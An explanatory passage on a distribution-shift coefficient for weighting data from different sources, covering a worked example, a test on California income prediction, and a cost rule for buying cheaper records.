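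Suppose the target differs from the current data by 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02 on three features. A candidate month that differs from the current data by 0.08, −0.06 and 0.03 has a coefficient of 0.96, whereas one that differs by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.01. The second month is closer to the current data but differs in the wrong direction. A real estimate needs many more than three features, and more features than candidate datasets.

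Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested the coefficient by predicting incomes in California from data on 30 Californians and 1,000 people from one other state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and data from states with higher coefficients generally led to lower errors. Weighting the two datasets optimally was never worse on average than pooling them.

They also derive how much cheaper data to buy. If each record from the target costs κ_1 and each record from another source costs κ_2, the next record from the other source is the better purchase as long as

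(κ_2/κ_1)·(δ²·n_2 + 1)² < 1,

where n_2 is the number of records already bought from that source. With δ² = 1/400 and a price of one quarter, the company should buy 400 of the cheaper records before it starts paying for target records.

These estimates assume that the size of the shift in the inputs indicates the size of the shift in the relationship between inputs and outcome. If a toll changed speeds but not trips, this assumption would fail, and the coefficient would give too much weight to rides from before the toll.
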